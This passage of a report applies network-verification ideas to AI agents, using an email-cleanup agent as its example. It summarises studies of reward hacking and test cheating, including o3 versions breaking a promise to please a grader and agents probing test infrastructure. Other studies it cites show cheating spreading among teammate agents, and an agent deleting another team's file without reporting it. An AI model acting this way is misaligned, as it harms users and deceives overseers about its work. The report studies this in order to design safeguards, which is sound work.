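Of the networking practices, asking users about specific examples has the best direct evidence of carrying over to other agents. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which has a language model write several candidate programs for a request, then looks for an input on which they disagree. If the request is to find the elements two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user answers no, it discards every program that keeps duplicates. The router prototype Clarify works the same way.

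TiCoder's test, unlike Clarify's, measured how much such questions help people. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder's help and 40% without it, and they reported less mental effort with it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, which are much easier to specify than a large program with many users. The examples that users approve remain useful as tests when someone changes the code later.

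Examples can also test a formal specification before any code exists. Software takes a correct output, alters it, and checks whether the specification rejects the altered version. The share of altered outputs rejected measures the specification's completeness, though only for the kinds of mistakes the software introduces. In Lahiri's account of tests on real Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one in eight known bugs.

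An email agent could use this method by sorting the 6,000 messages under several readings of "important" and asking about a few messages for which the result depends on the reading. This is an inference from studies of routers and short programs, neither of which tested the method on email. The agent would also miss the father's message if it counted as clutter under every reading.

### Tasks without a complete state model

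Engineers can describe a router's possible behaviour exactly, but *Agents as Software* (2026) calls the programming model of AI agents implicit, probabilistic and only partially specified. Even ordinary software can be hard to describe formally. Lahiri, for example, asks what a condition on a program's output would mean for code that responds to events arriving at unpredictable times.

The mailbox falls between the two. Each message has a date, a sender and a folder, so software can check that all 6,000 are still recoverable. Messages have no field for importance, so a proof could not cover the part of the request the owner cares about most. Cedar had a similar limit in the medical test, where it could block a change to a record but not a misleading statement to a doctor.

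It therefore seems sensible to formalise the effects of the agent's tools even where nobody can formalise the goal. Several networking practices need only that much. These are also inferences, because the studies of other agents did not test them:

- After each batch, compare everything outside the old email with its earlier state, including recent messages, filters and forwarding settings. This adapts Alibaba's default that "others do not change".
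- Get the number of recoverable messages from the mail server instead of relying on the agent's report.
- Keep a record of every move where the agent can't edit it, so that the owner can undo a batch.
- Start with 20 messages from different years and senders, because a trial on newsletters alone wouldn't exercise the agent's judgement about personal mail.

### Agents that look for loopholes

A policy compiler can exploit a gap in its instructions by accident, as the hospital's solver could with guests' web traffic. Unlike a solver, an agent may have information about who will check its output and what they will look for. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's attempts and training reinforces whatever scored well. A model trained this way can learn to do the task or only to satisfy the grader.

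The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's leadership valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in the other, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

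The table shows how often models from two stages in the training of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's choice depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. In a separate example, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model deliberately gave an even number. These were intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, so the percentages don't apply to released products. The results do show that training can produce an agent that treats a written limit mainly as a clue to what somebody will check.

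Released models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report this rate, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, although the two came out within a week of each other. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst of the 20 models tested. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

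One of the test cases resembles the email request. An agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting the deletion. A limit that kept every file recoverable would have protected the other team, even though the request never mentioned them.

Explicit prohibitions in a prompt reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating was 33.0% with no warning and 8.5% with a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating despite the warning, and four cheated more than they had without it. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. These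 rates are probably higher than an office agent's would be, because much of the skill in hacking is finding an unintended way in. The shift is still a reason to limit outcomes, since an agent can look for a method the list doesn't forbid.

Feedback needs more care with agents than with compilers. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A network team can safely keep every rejected configuration where its software can read it, but it may be better to hide an agent's rejected work from its teammates. Vaid's abstract reports no test of this.

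Overeagerness may be a bigger worry for the mailbox's owner than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, with some complaints in several categories. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people may be more likely to notice a deleted folder than a faked test result. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 involved both overreach and deception. A limit on permanent deletion would help whether the agent was overeager or deceptive, as long as the agent couldn't change the limit.

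### A shared specification for a team of agents

Intent-based networks keep one shared record of intent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on teams of Claude models. In the main task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

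No program could meet both the sepsis target and the cost limit. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost per patient would be at least $1,445. A network verifier would have reported the conflict, but the agents had to deliver a program anyway. Single agents gave more weight to catching sepsis than teams did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

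Agents in teams mostly kept to their assigned parts. They were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, and less likely to fix harm when they found it. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies, and estimated their effects across all five models:

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Manager writes a shared safety specification | 15 points |
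| One coder leads on safety and may change any file | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |
| A single agent does all the work | 24 points |

The specification made the agents more cautious within their own parts but didn't make them test the whole program more often, whereas the safety lead did. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. In a second task, recommending news articles, using the specification and the lead together brought teams to within a few points of a single agent for four of the five models.

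The study covers only Claude models, and the goals it used were designed to conflict. Within those limits, it supports publishing a specification and suggests that someone also needs to be responsible for checking the whole result against that specification, as assurance does in a network. If three agents divide the mailbox by year, each can follow its instructions while nobody checks whether the owner can still find the tenancy agreement.

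### When written constraints get in the way

A capable model may infer the purpose of a request from context better than its user could write it down, and some of the evidence supports this. The single agents in the sepsis task had no safety instructions, yet they did better than teams with a written specification but no safety lead. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, so an agent can complete varied tasks with very little cheating. Rules reduced the household robot's success on safe tasks and would have stopped nearly every update to the medical records.

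But an agent can understand a purpose and still not act on it. The late version of o3 had learned from the documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but it broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted something else. The models that cheated in the hacking challenges had been explicitly told not to. Being better at inferring the purpose would have made no difference in either case. Greater capability also doesn't reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task.

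None of these studies compares an agent that infers its user's purpose with one that works under written limits on the same tasks. The case for combining the two approaches is therefore partly an inference from networking, where operators put hard limits on a few outcomes and let software choose among the rest. The combination works best when the limits cover actions that nobody can undo. The agent's judgement is probably good enough for archiving messages, since the owner can search for one archived by mistake, but permanent deletion needs a limit because it could destroy the only copy of a contract.

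Even that limit can block what the owner wanted. If the mailbox is full, keeping every message recoverable leaves it full. The owner could then lift the limit for shop newsletters and keep it for everything else. The agent can propose this and list the affected senders, but the owner has to give permission through software that the agent can't change.
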